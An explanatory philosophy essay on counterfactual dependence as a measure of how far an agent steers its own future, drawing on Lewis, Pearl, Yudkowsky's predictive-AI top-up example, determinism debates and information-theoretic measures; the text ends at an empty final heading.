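# Counterfactual dependence as a measure of how far an agent steers its own future

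## The question and the ideas needed to state it

An outcome depends counterfactually on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Philosophers have used this relation since the 1970s to analyse causation, and epidemiologists and economists use a mathematical version of it to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. It could also be used to measure how far an agent (anyone or anything that chooses between actions) steers its own future. An agent steers its future more if choosing differently would have changed that future more. This measure is fairly easy to apply to an agent acting alone, but hard to apply when a second agent adjusts its behaviour to what the first one does.

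Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, gives the best-known example of the difficulty in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He imagines a very powerful AI that knows a person's mind and circumstances well enough to forecast that the person will earn $999,750 without help. The AI wants the person to make at least $1,000,000, so it hands over $250 and leaves. The person then earns $999,750, as forecast, and ends up with $1,000,000. How much of that million did the person bring about?

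One answer is 99.975 percent, because the person earned $999,750 of the money and the AI gave them only $250. Another answer is zero, because if the person had done no work, the AI would have foreseen that too and given them the full $1,000,000. On this view, the person would have had a million dollars either way, so their apparent steering was an illusion.

People who give these two answers can agree on everything that actually happened, including who worked, who paid, and how much. They disagree about what would have happened if the person had worked less, and decision theorists are divided over how to interpret that "if" when someone has already predicted the choice. Stating the disagreement properly requires some concepts that are easier to explain with a simpler example, a lamp.

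### A lamp, a switch and an intervention

Consider a lamp, its wall switch, the electricity supply and a person who may or may not want light. Each of these gives a *variable*, something that can take any one of several values. Let W be 1 if the person wants light and 0 if not. Let S be 1 if the switch is up and 0 if it is down, E be 1 if the electricity is on and 0 if it is off, and L be 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. S is the *choice variable*, the one whose value the agent sets by choosing. L is the *outcome variable*, the one that may or may not turn out differently as a result. Two equations connect them:

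S := W

L := S × E

The person puts the switch up if they want light, and the lamp is lit only if the switch is up and the electricity is on. These two rules make up a *structural model*, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes. W (whether the person wants light) and E (whether the electricity is on) have no equations, because their values come from outside the model. The lamp also depends on other conditions, such as an intact bulb, which are left out of the equations and assumed to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) similarly describes a gas grill with equations that include the gas, the knob and the igniter, and assumes there is enough oxygen to keep a flame going.

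The sign := replaces the ordinary equals sign because, as *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) explains, a structural equation is not reversible. In school algebra, if E is 1 and L is 0, the lamp's equation implies that S is 0. Somebody who sees a dark lamp in a house with power can likewise conclude that the switch is down. But smashing the bulb would darken the lamp without moving the switch. The equation describes how changing the switch affects the lamp, so it can't be used to work out what acting on the lamp would do to the switch.

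An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x from outside and leaves the rest of the model as it is. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) does this by replacing the function that normally produces X with the constant x. Suppose that one evening the person wants light and the power is on, so W = 1 and E = 1, which makes S = 1 and L = 1. To find out what would have happened with the switch down, apply do(S = 0), which replaces S := W with S := 0. The lamp's equation stays the same and now yields L = 0 × 1 = 0, so the lamp would have been dark. W is still 1, because the intervention does not change what the person wanted in order to explain why the switch is down.

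In symbols, write M for the model, u for the values of everything that comes from outside it (here W = 1 and E = 1), and M<sub>x</sub> for the model after do(X = x). Then

Y<sub>x</sub>(u) = Y<sub>M<sub>x</sub></sub>(u)

The left side is the value that Y would have had in circumstances u if X had been x. The right side is the solution for Y in the altered model, with the same circumstances u. If the circumstances are uncertain, a probability distribution over them replaces u. For example, if the electricity has a 90 percent chance of being on, the lamp has a 90 percent chance of being lit under do(S = 1) and no chance under do(S = 0).

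All of this assumes that changing one equation leaves the others alone, an assumption known as modularity or invariance. Whether it holds depends on the system being modelled. In a badly wired house, putting the switch up might trip the fuse. E would then depend on S, and a model without an equation for that dependence would give wrong answers about the lamp, even if the arithmetic were correct. The top-up case has a more troublesome form of the same problem, because the AI's gift may depend on how hard the person is going to work.

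### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis defined counterfactual dependence in terms of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things could have been, before structural models became the usual way to work it out. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts with single sentences of the form "if A were true, C would be true". Such a sentence is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not, where "closer" means more similar overall. (If A is impossible, Lewis counts the sentence as trivially true.) For example, if the switch were down, the lamp would be dark, because some world with the switch down and the lamp dark is closer to the actual world than any with the switch down and the lamp lit, which would need some further change, such as a new wire round the switch.

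Dependence combines several such sentences. Take two lists of alternatives of the same length, A1, A2 and so on, and C1, C2 and so on, where no two entries in the same list can both hold. The Cs depend counterfactually on the As if C1 would hold if A1 did, C2 would hold if A2 did, and so on. Lewis's example is a working barometer, which would have shown a different reading for each pressure the air might have had. When the question is only whether an event occurs, each list has two entries, and if both events took place, the test reduces to one sentence. In Andreas and Guenther's (2022) version, event *e* depends on event *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*.

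Lewis's lists ask for a different outcome under every alternative. That is a lot to ask of a choice with many options, two of which may well come to the same thing. For a choice variable X and an outcome variable Y it is more useful to say that Y depends on X, among a given set of alternatives, if at least two of them, x and x′, give different results:

Y<sub>x</sub>(u) ≠ Y<sub>x′</sub>(u)

With only two options and two possible outcomes, as with the lamp, this condition and Lewis's coincide.

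In practice one evaluates a counterfactual by changing the choice and computing forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) borrows an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. What if she had not cracked it? Keep everything as it was until just before eight, take out the cracking, and let events run on from there in the ordinary way. No egg goes into the pan, and Gretta does not eat one. It would be a mistake to keep the breakfast fixed as well and suppose that the egg somehow got into the pan in its shell. (Whether one may change the choice like this when earlier events had already settled it is the problem of determinism.)

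Lewis thought that control requires two dependences. "The outcome depends on what I do", as he put it, and what I do depends on which outcome I want. The lamp model has both, since L depends on S and S depends on W. If the person flipped the switch according to a coin toss, the lamp would still depend on the switch but no longer on the person's wishes, and we would not say that the person controlled it. Dependence on the choice is therefore necessary for control in Lewis's sense, but not sufficient.

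### Getting what one wants

An agent can get the outcome it wanted even when that outcome does not depend on its choice. For example, a pedestrian who wants the light at a crossing to turn green presses the button, and half a minute later the light turns green. The lights at this crossing run on a timer, and the button does nothing. The correct equation for the light therefore includes the timer but not the button, so an intervention that stops her from pressing has no effect on the light.

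At the next crossing the button works, but she no longer believes that buttons do anything, so she does not press it and the light stays red. The outcome depended entirely on her choice, yet she did not get what she wanted. An observer who kept a record of green lights would count a success at the timed crossing and a failure at this one, where she had influence. How much people steered depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it can't be determined from a list of what they wanted and what they got. In this case, it requires the equation for the light.

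### Alternatives and descriptions

A claim of dependence is incomplete unless it specifies which variable is changed, which alternatives are considered, and how the outcome is described. Much of the argument about the million dollars comes from leaving one of these unstated.

Measuring counterfactual dependence first requires choosing which variable to change. A reader commenting on *Free to Optimize* proposed to settle the case by asking how much money the person would have made without the AI. The answer is $999,750, which the reader took to confirm the 99.975 percent. But this comparison removes the AI and leaves the person's work as it was, so it measures what the AI's presence added, which is $250. Measuring how much depended on the person's work requires changing the work and leaving the AI in place. Both calculations are legitimate, but they can give very different numbers, and a small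 contribution from the AI does not by itself show that the rest depended on the person.

The list of alternatives matters just as much. In the encyclopedia's grill model, the gas knob can be set to off, low, medium or high. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, these settings leave the meat raw, rare, medium or well done, respectively. Whether the meat gets cooked at all does not depend on the knob if the alternatives are only low, medium and high, because the meat cooks at all three. It does depend on the knob if "off" is included, even though the grill is unchanged. A person who says "it made no difference what I did" has some range of options in mind, and may be right about that range but wrong about a wider one.

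Whether an outcome depends on the grill's knob can also vary with how the outcome is described. Among low, medium and high, the setting affects how well done the meat is, but not whether it gets cooked. Lewis raised this point in a footnote about the death of Socrates. If Socrates had fled Athens and a lion had eaten him, the particular death he actually died would not have occurred, but there would still have been an event to call "the death of Socrates". So his particular death depended on his staying in Athens, but on this supposition the fact that he died did not.

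In the top-up case, whether the outcome depends on the person's choice is relative both to how the outcome is described and to which options are included. Suppose, as those who answer "none" do, that the gift would have made up whatever shortfall the AI foresaw, and that the person has three options. If the person does nothing, the AI gives $1,000,000. If the person earns $999,750, the AI gives $250, so the total is again $1,000,000. If the person works much harder and earns $1,200,000, the AI has no reason to add anything, because its goal is that the person has *at least* a million. All three options leave the person with at least a million dollars, so that outcome does not depend on the choice. The exact total does, but only because the third option is included. With only the first two, the total would be $1,000,000 whichever the person chose.

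Another reader replied to Yudkowsky that someone who pursues wealth gets a pittance from the AI and goes on to earn riches, while someone who does nothing gets a fortune and lives in idleness. The bank balance may be the same, but a life of work and a life of leisure are different futures, and which one the person gets depends on their choice. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that *nothing* about the future depended on the person, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that having the million didn't depend on them.

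Outcomes can be described so finely that they depend on almost every choice. If the person had worn a different coat to work, the future would have contained a million dollars and a different coat. This dependence is real, but it is trivial to find and is a poor measure of steering. A useful description has to pick out something the agent cares about, which cannot be derived from the model. For a person who only wants to be a millionaire, the relevant outcome is the total. If the person wants to have *earned* a million, the outcome also includes where the money came from, and a good deal of it may still depend on their choices, even with the same AI and the same $250.

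## Why a determined future can still depend on a choice

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If it is true, then on the evening when the person switched on the lamp, the state of the world at noon had already settled that the lamp would be lit at eight. It is tempting to conclude that the switch made no difference. The argument goes:

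1. The state of the world at noon settles whether the lamp is lit at eight.
2. Nothing that happens after noon can make a difference to something that noon has already settled.
3. The person chooses what to do with the switch after noon.
4. So whether the lamp is lit does not depend on the person's choice.

If this argument worked for the lamp, it would work for every outcome and every agent. A measure of steering would always be zero, and the person in the top-up case would have brought about none of the million dollars, even with no AI around.

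A person's choice to switch on a lamp can make a difference even if the state of the world at noon determines that the lamp will be lit. It determines this by determining that the person will want light and will therefore put the switch up. If the choice made no difference because it was already determined, the same would be true of the electricity and the bulb, and nobody thinks the lamp would have lit without them.

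The conclusion that the lamp would have been lit whatever the person did is a form of *fatalism*, a claim about what would have happened under other choices. It does not follow from determinism, which is a claim about which future follows from the actual past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes determinism as a contingent and empirical claim about the laws of nature, so physics may or may not support it.

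### Two deterministic programs

A pair of very small programs shows the gap. Each has a variable P for the past, C for the choice and O for the outcome, and each variable is either 0 or 1. In the first program the past produces the choice and the choice produces the outcome:

C := P

O := C

In the second, the past produces the choice and the outcome separately:

C := P

O := P

Both programs are deterministic. If P is 1, both give C = 1 and O = 1, and if P is 0, both give C = 0 and O = 0. Someone who watched a million runs of each could not tell them apart. Their outputs can differ only when an intervention on C replaces the line C := P.

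| | Past → choice → outcome | Past → choice and past → outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P = 1, no intervention | O = 1 | O = 1 |
| P = 1, do(C = 0) | O = 0 | O = 1 |
| P = 0, no intervention | O = 0 | O = 0 |
| P = 0, do(C = 1) | O = 1 | O = 0 |

The outcome follows the choice in every row of the first program but does not depend on it in the second. If a fair coin sets P, then do(C = 1) makes O = 1 certain in the first program. In the second, the probability of O = 1 is 50 percent under both do(C = 1) and do(C = 0).

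Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, writes the fatalist's thought as an equation between probabilities. If the past already gives a certain outcome probability 1, then learning what the agent does cannot alter that probability, so the agent seems to have no influence left to exert. For the toy programs the equation is

p(O | P) = p(O | P, C)

This is true of both programs, including the one in which O depends entirely on C. The equation shows that a person who knows P can predict O without knowing C, but it leaves open whether changing C would change O. Yudkowsky thinks the equation misleads people because they picture the agent as standing outside physics and competing with it for control. If people are made of physical stuff, then physics also settles whatever they settle by choosing.

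In an earlier essay, *Timeless Control* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that fatalists are imagining something like a "Determinator". At 6:00 it writes down what a person will choose at 7:00 and, as a separate entry, whether the light bulb will be on at 7:02. This is how the second program works. Yudkowsky has two objections to the idea that the real world works this way. In physics as we know it, causes act on their immediate neighbourhood in space and time, so the past can affect the bulb only through the events in between. And nobody could calculate the later state from the earlier one without also calculating something that looks exactly like the moment of choice.

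The difference can also be tested, even in a deterministic world. Suppose a coin toss sets the switch on each of a hundred evenings, and the lamp is lit on exactly the evenings when the coin put the switch up. A defender of the second program then has to say that earlier events determined the coin and the lamp separately, yet made them agree all hundred times.

A determined choice can also be a reasoned one. Suppose the first program, instead of copying P into C, calculates what O would be if C were 0 and if C were 1, then outputs the value of C that gives the result it ranks higher. One of the two calculations describes something that will never happen, and the program can't determine which until it has finished. Yudkowsky treats this as the central fact about deciding. A deterministic agent has to consider worlds in which its reasoning ends differently than it actually will, and considering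 them is part of how the past produces the outcome.

### The Author's world

Fatalism would be true in some possible worlds. Yudkowsky imagines one where an alien Author has written a novel about the twentieth century and re-enacts it with living people, using hidden machines to make events follow the text. The Author has decreed the Second World War, so it happens on schedule whatever Hitler decides. If he refuses his part, the machines alter him or give some other German dreams of grandeur.

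In a model, the machinery is an extra variable that responds to the choice. Suppose the script calls for O = 1. The machinery supplies a correction M, and the outcome is the sum of the choice and the correction:

M := 1 − C

O := C + M

O is now 1 whether C is 0 or 1. This doesn't require determinism, since the machinery would also cancel the effect of C if C came from a truly random coin toss with no earlier cause. A deterministic world can therefore be full of dependence, while an indeterministic world can have none for some outcome. Dependence disappears when a mechanism would have compensated for a different choice. An AI that would make up any shortfall in a person's earnings is such a mechanism, although it protects only one outcome. Even the Author's machines leave some things to the players, since which German starts the war may still depend on Hitler.

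As far as Yudkowsky knows, our world has no such machinery. He thinks fatalism appeals to people partly because physicists describe spacetime as a single four-dimensional block containing every event, and we tend to imagine the block as a painting. The laws of physics connect each part of the block to the next, whereas changing one spot on a painting leaves the rest as it was. Imagining the block as a painting therefore makes it seem that a different choice today would leave tomorrow unchanged. Someone who reasoned this way would have to say that if a black hole had swallowed the Solar System in 1933, the Allies would still have won World War II.

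The word "change" adds to the confusion. A lamp can change between 7:00 and 7:02 because we can compare its state at two times, but its state at exactly 7:02 can't change. If control meant changing a single moment, nobody would control anything, whether or not determinism is true. Yudkowsky prefers to say that a choice *determines* the outcome. He does think that the future a system would have without outside interference can change. For example, when someone stops a rock rolling down a hill, its future without further interference changes from reaching the bottom to staying where it is.

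He also points out that the past is as fixed as the future. If someone rescued three children from a fire at half past six, we still say an hour later that the rescue made a difference, even though the past can no longer be altered. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a fixed event can't depend on a choice. It is a weaker defence of free will, because an opponent can say that the rescuer had other options at half past six and that the outcome became fixed only afterwards.

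### What would have been different

In the first program, the line C := P rules out a run with P = 1 and C = 0, so evaluating do(C = 0) when P = 1 means imagining a run that the program could never produce by itself. The same problem arises for people in a deterministic world. If the person had left the switch down, then either the past would have been different or something would have happened that violated the laws of nature, and it is not obvious which of these we should imagine.

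In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) argues that we should hold the past fixed and allow a small breach of law just before the choice. He is replying to an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the button to launch America's nuclear missiles. If everything was in working order, there would have been a nuclear war. But on Lewis's theory, what would have happened is what happens in the closest world where Nixon presses the button, and a world where the signal fizzles out in the wire seems much closer to ours than one that ends in nuclear war. To answer the objection, Lewis compares four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

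| World | Past | Breaches of the actual laws | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Same until just before the button | One small one, before | Nuclear war |
| w2 | Different at every moment | None | Whatever the laws produce |
| w3 | Same until just before the button | One small one before, one small one after | No war, but traces remain |
| w4 | Same until just before the button | One small one before, one enormous one after | No war and no traces |

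The small breach in w1 might be a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. Lewis calls it a miracle, meaning only that it breaks the laws of the actual world. In w3 a second miracle stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and his gin bottle is emptier than it would have been. Removing every such trace, as in w4, takes a vast number of separate miracles.

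Lewis wants w1 to be the closest world, and he ranks the kinds of similarity to get that result. The most important is avoiding large, widespread breaches of law, which rules out w4. The second is matching as much of history as possible exactly, which rules out w2, because two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws and differ at one moment differ at every moment. The third is avoiding small breaches, and rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. This rules out w3, because its second breach produces only a rough resemblance.

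Like the Author's machines, the second miracles in w3 and w4 push history back towards its old course after someone has chosen differently. Yudkowsky rejects them for a similar reason. Imagining a different choice already breaks the law that linked the choice to the agent's earlier state, and he sees no reason to add more disruptions just to restore the original future.

A *backtracking counterfactual* changes the past to explain how the different choice came about. In an example Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If we keep yesterday as it was, Jack would refuse if Jim asked him for help today. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so we could instead backtrack and conclude that if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

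Lewis allows that the second answer can be true in a conversation that invites it. He sets it aside because we usually keep the past fixed when we use counterfactuals, and because unlimited backtracking would make them useless. If every earlier moment had to differ, we would know far too little to say how things would have gone. The second answer is also unsuitable for a measure of steering, because it makes whether Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday depend on what Jim does today, and so would give Jim credit for steering something that was over before he acted.

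Lewis holds the past fixed except for a short transition just before the supposed event, when things can depart from what actually happened. If someone had struck a match at noon that was lying a foot from the matchbox, for example, the match would have had to start moving before noon. For most outcomes people care about, this exception makes no practical difference.

### The open future

We think of the future as open and the past as closed, and Lewis believes the reason is counterfactual dependence. If we acted differently now, the future would be different but the past would not. The open future consists of the futures that would follow from the various things we might do, which is compatible with determinism. Our greater knowledge of the past doesn't explain the difference, because ancient history doesn't feel open even when we are ignorant of it. Indeterminism doesn't explain it either,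 because Lewis thinks the reasons for believing in it apply equally in both directions of time.

Lewis's explanation of *why* dependence runs forward in time has turned out to be weaker. He thought his ranking of worlds produced the direction by itself, because a small miracle can make a world depart from ours but only an enormous one can bring it exactly back. Elga disputes this in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000), using his example of Gretta and the egg. If we run the laws of physics backwards from a few minutes after eight, the fried egg uncooks itself and returns to its shell, but only because its molecules are arranged with extraordinary precision. If we first disturb them slightly, the egg stays in the pan as we go further back. So there is a world in which Gretta never cracked the egg, one small miracle took place after eight, and everything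 from then on matches our world exactly. Lewis's ranking gives no good reason to count that world as more distant than the ordinary one in which she goes without breakfast.

This problem is serious for Lewis's theory but less serious for the measure. Lewis also considers a simpler rule that assumes the direction from the start. It is in effect the usual method for cases like Gretta's breakfast, where we change the choice and compute forward. He rejects it as a general theory because it can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about any particular time, and because it rules out time travel by definition. He grants that it works well over a wide range of ordinary cases. Questions about how much an outcome depended on a choice nearly always concern a choice at a definite time, so the simpler rule is usually enough.

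The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *The Open Universe* (2024), starts from the physics of heat instead. The early universe was highly ordered, so events leave traces in their future and not in their past. A woman who walks across a beach, for example, can expect footprints afterwards. An agent who knows this can choose an action based on the traces it will leave. Ismael's account requires no miracles and does not assume that causes come before effects.

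Ismael adds that an agent cannot treat her own future as something already there to be known. Suppose someone offers $10,000 to anyone who can predict which way a simple switch will go, but the predictor has to reveal the prediction to the switch, which then does the opposite. No one can win the bet, even though the switch is completely deterministic. People can behave the same way. Someone might spend all night deciding to take the cautious option, hear their partner say "I knew you'd do that", and angrily do the reverse. Ismael says that because what an agent does depends on what she decides, she can't work out what she will do without settling what she will decide, and she can only settle that by deciding.

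This explains well why the future feels open to an agent who believes in determinism, but it does not show that any particular outcome depends on her. People in the Author's world would have just as much trouble predicting their own decisions, but the war would still come. Ismael herself says nothing we do will stop the next eclipse.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose based on what each option would bring about, so the theory relies on counterfactuals of Lewis's kind. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has devised cases in which relying on these counterfactuals seems to lead to terrible choices. In one, from *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), an agent chooses between two bets on the proposition P that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now.

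| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is about the past, and the past does not depend on what the agent does now. Causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1, which leaves the agent $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. But if determinism is true, P is false by definition for everyone who takes Bet 1, so they lose a dollar, while everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one. To win the $10 prize, someone would have to take Bet 1 even though their past caused them to take Bet 2.

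In a companion case about the laws, an agent is almost certain that a particular deterministic theory is true, and she gets a dollar for correctly answering whether it is. Suppose the theory is true and she affirms it. On Lewis's rule, if she had denied it, a small breach of law would have come first, so the theory would have been false and her denial correct. If the theory is true and she denies it, then by the same rule affirming it would also have been wrong. The two answers earn the same amount whenever the theory is true, and denial earns more in the unlikely event that it is false. So under this rule, she should deny something she is almost sure of.

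Sandgren and Williamson (2021), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, reply that only some counterfactuals are relevant to a decision. If we leave out those in which the agent does something that the supposed past and laws exclude, then taking Bet 1 loses a dollar and taking Bet 2 wins one, so she takes Bet 2. Another reply is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. This also gives sensible advice about both bets, but it makes some facts about the past depend on present choices, which Lewis wanted to avoid. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist*, argues that no small repair will satisfy everyone. He proves that no decision theory in a wide class can both recommend affirming a deterministic theory the agent is confident of and always recommend the option that does better whatever the facts outside her influence are.

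Ahmed's cases are a problem for a general theory of rational choice, but they matter little for the lamp. It would have been dark with the switch down whether we imagine a few extra neurons firing or a slightly different past. These two methods give different results when the outcome includes facts about the laws or about what led to the choice. Bets like Ahmed's are rare, but the methods can also differ when a helper acts on a prediction, because the helper is responding to what led to the choice.

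### Dependence without freedom

The best-known argument that determinism rules out free will is the *consequence argument*, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed in the 1970s and 1980s. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* gives a short version. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither is up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either.

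In symbols, let H be a complete description of the world at some time long before anyone was born, together with the laws of nature. Let Np mean that p is true and nobody can make it false. Let q be the statement that the person puts the switch up at eight. Then:

N(H)

Necessarily, if H then q

Therefore N(q)

The second line follows from determinism. The step to the third line relies on the rule that if nobody can make a claim false, nobody can make any claim it entails false either.

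Van Inwagen's argument does not repeat the fatalist's mistake. It allows that the past determines the lamp's state *through* the person's choice, and that the lamp would have been dark if the switch had been down. He argues that the person was not able to leave the switch down.

Lewis replied to van Inwagen in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). Suppose it was predetermined that I would keep my hand on my desk, but I was able to raise it. If I had, some law would have been broken. Lewis distinguishes a weak and a strong ability to break laws. The weak one is the ability to do something such that, if I did it, a law would have been broken. The strong one is the ability to do something that would itself break a law or cause a breach of one. Raising my hand requires only the weak ability, because the breach would have come earlier, perhaps in my brain, and raising my hand would not have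 caused it. Raising my hand faster than light would require the strong ability, which nobody has. According to Lewis, van Inwagen's premise that we cannot make the laws false is plausible only if it means that we lack the strong ability, but his argument works only if it means that we lack the weak one.

A review of *Thinking about Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes van Inwagen calling Lewis's paper "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism", the view that free will and determinism can both exist. Van Inwagen still objected that Lewis's position commits people with free will to being able to perform miracles. The reviewer sides with Lewis, and Helen Beebee partly agrees with him in *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited*. She denies that acting freely in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles, but argues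 that Lewis's own view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we have it. She thinks he can fix this only with a broadly conditional account of ability, on which being able to do something depends roughly on what one would do if one tried or wanted to. Incompatibilists usually reject such accounts, so the two sides still disagree about what it is to be able to do something.

An incompatibilist can therefore accept everything in the lamp model, including both dependences that Lewis required for control, but denies that the person could have acted differently, given the past and the laws. This denial matters because the measure compares the results of at least two alternatives. If only the actual choice counted as an alternative, the measure would have nothing to compare.

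The conditional account provides the looser notion of an alternative that the measure needs. Leaving the switch down counts as an alternative because the person would have done it if they had wanted darkness, but lighting the lamp by thought alone doesn't, because wanting to do that would not have worked. Whether such alternatives are enough for free will, or for deserving praise and blame, is a separate question, since nobody thinks the first toy program is free even though its outcome depends completely on the choice.

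## Putting a number on dependence

The outcome depends completely on the choice in the first toy program and not at all in the second. Most real choices fall in between. A student who revises is more likely to pass but may still fail, and a driver who takes the back roads still gets home, but later. To say how far such people steer their futures, we need a measure with more than two values.

Lewis's 1973 definition is about whether one event would have happened without another. *Causation As Influence* (2000) also covers when and how the event would have happened. In Lewis's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. So the time at which the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw,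 even though whether it shatters does not. The way it shatters also depends on her throw, because Billy's rock has a different weight, spin and aim.

Lewis therefore compares *alterations* of an event, his term for slightly different versions of it or slightly different events in its place. C1, C2 and so on are a range of alterations of the cause C, none of them too distant from what actually happened. C influences E if E1 would have occurred had C1 occurred, E2 had C2 occurred, and so on, and at least some of the Es differ. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

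Changes to Billy's throw would still have made some difference to how the bottle broke, because his rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, as does a distant planet. If any difference in the way the bottle breaks is enough for influence, nearly everything that happened beforehand influenced it. Lewis answers that influence comes in degrees, and that Suzy's throw has far more of it than Billy's.

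Looking at a range of alterations also reveals dependence that a single comparison misses. In another of Lewis's examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who always obey the senior officer, advance. If either officer had kept quiet, the soldiers would still have advanced. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, but they would have advanced whatever the sergeant had shouted. An observer who compared the major's order only with silence would wrongly conclude that the major had no influence.

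Lewis says that influence "admits of degree in a rough and multidimensional way". It is greater when the cause has more alterations, when they are more varied, and when their effects differ more from each other. He offers no formula for combining these three factors, and he considers only deterministic laws. A measure of steering also has to cover outcomes that a choice only makes more or less likely.

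### Differences in probability

Suppose the lamp's switch is faulty. On 10 percent of evenings, at random, the lamp does the opposite of what it should, staying dark with the switch up or lighting with the switch down. The simplest measure of how much the lamp depends on the switch is the difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(L = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(L = 1 | do(S = 0))

Here Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Over 100 evenings, always putting the switch up would give about 80 more lit evenings than always leaving it down. Epidemiologists call this quantity a risk difference and use it to compare people who take a drug with people who don't.

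If the switch fails half the time, Δ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the switch's position makes no difference to the chance that the lamp is on. If it fails 90 percent of the time, Δ is −0.8. The lamp then depends on the switch as much as it did at 10 percent, but in the opposite direction, so someone who knows this can use the switch in reverse.

The probability difference is easy to understand, but it compares only two options and covers only one outcome. In a corridor with four doors, each leading to a different room, the difference between taking door 1 and taking door 2 is 1 − 0 = 1 for the outcome "ends up in room 1". A perfect light switch also scores 1, although the person in the corridor can choose among four outcomes and the person at the switch between only two. The score also leaves out how much the outcome matters, so a switch that scores 0.8 when it controls the light in a cupboard would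 score the same if it controlled the one in a lighthouse.

### Range and slope

When the outcome is a quantity such as money, we can ask how much of it depends on the choice. The *range* compares the best and worst averages that the options can produce:

Range = largest mean(Y | do(X = x)) − smallest mean(Y | do(X = x))

The *slope* gives the change in the outcome per unit of change in the choice:

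Slope = [mean(Y | do(X = x′)) − mean(Y | do(X = x))] / (x′ − x)

A worker who earns $20 an hour and can work from 0 to 40 hours a week has a weekly pay range of $800 and a slope of $20 per hour. In the top-up case, if the AI would make up any shortfall below $1,000,000, each extra dollar the person earns reduces the gift by a dollar. The slope of their total with respect to their earnings is therefore zero up to $1,000,000 and 1 beyond it.

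Unlike a difference in probability, both of these numbers reflect what is at stake. They also have units, so comparing a worker's influence on her wages with her influence on the temperature of her house requires first putting both on a common scale.

Slope is also a poor measure of dependence at the top of a smooth curve, where it is zero. Suppose a baker has found the oven temperature that gives the best bread. Making the oven slightly hotter or cooler hardly changes the bread, so the measure gives her its lowest score, even though the bread depends heavily on the temperature and would burn if she turned it up far enough.

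The range avoids this problem by including all the options, but this makes it sensitive to options that nobody would take. Anyone who could burn their life savings has a range at least as large as those savings. Lewis's condition that the alterations must not be "too distant" would exclude some of these options, but he gives no rule for what counts as too distant.

Averages can also hide differences between choices. Suppose someone can either take $500 or toss a fair coin for $1,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $500 on average, so the range is zero, even though the two choices can never lead to the same amount.

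### Counting in bits

Information theory provides measures that compare whole distributions of outcomes. They start from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log<sub>2</sub> p(y)

The sum is over the possible outcomes, and the logarithm to base 2 makes the unit a *bit*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits. An outcome that is certain has none. A lamp that is lit with probability 0.9 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since an observer can usually guess its state but will sometimes be wrong.

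To compare two options, let P be the distribution of outcomes under one option and Q the distribution under the other, and let M be the average of the two. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between them is

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

If a fair coin picks the option and an observer sees only the outcome, the divergence is the average amount the observer learns about which option the coin picked. It is 0 when P and Q are the same, because the observer learns nothing, and 1 bit when they have no outcome in common, because the observer can always tell which option was picked.

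For the switch that fails 10 percent of the time, M gives a 50 percent chance of light, so H(M) = 1. P and Q each have an entropy of 0.47, so the divergence is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The divergence between the $500 and the coin toss, where the range was zero, is 1 bit. But it is also 1 bit between receiving $500 and receiving $501, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the outcomes, not how far apart they are.

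The divergence compares two options at a time, so it can never exceed 1 bit. *Mutual information* extends the same idea to any number of options:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once the choice is known. If a person in the corridor with four doors picks one at random, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the room before the choice is known and none after, so the mutual information is 2 bits. With two equally likely options, mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

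### Why watching is not enough

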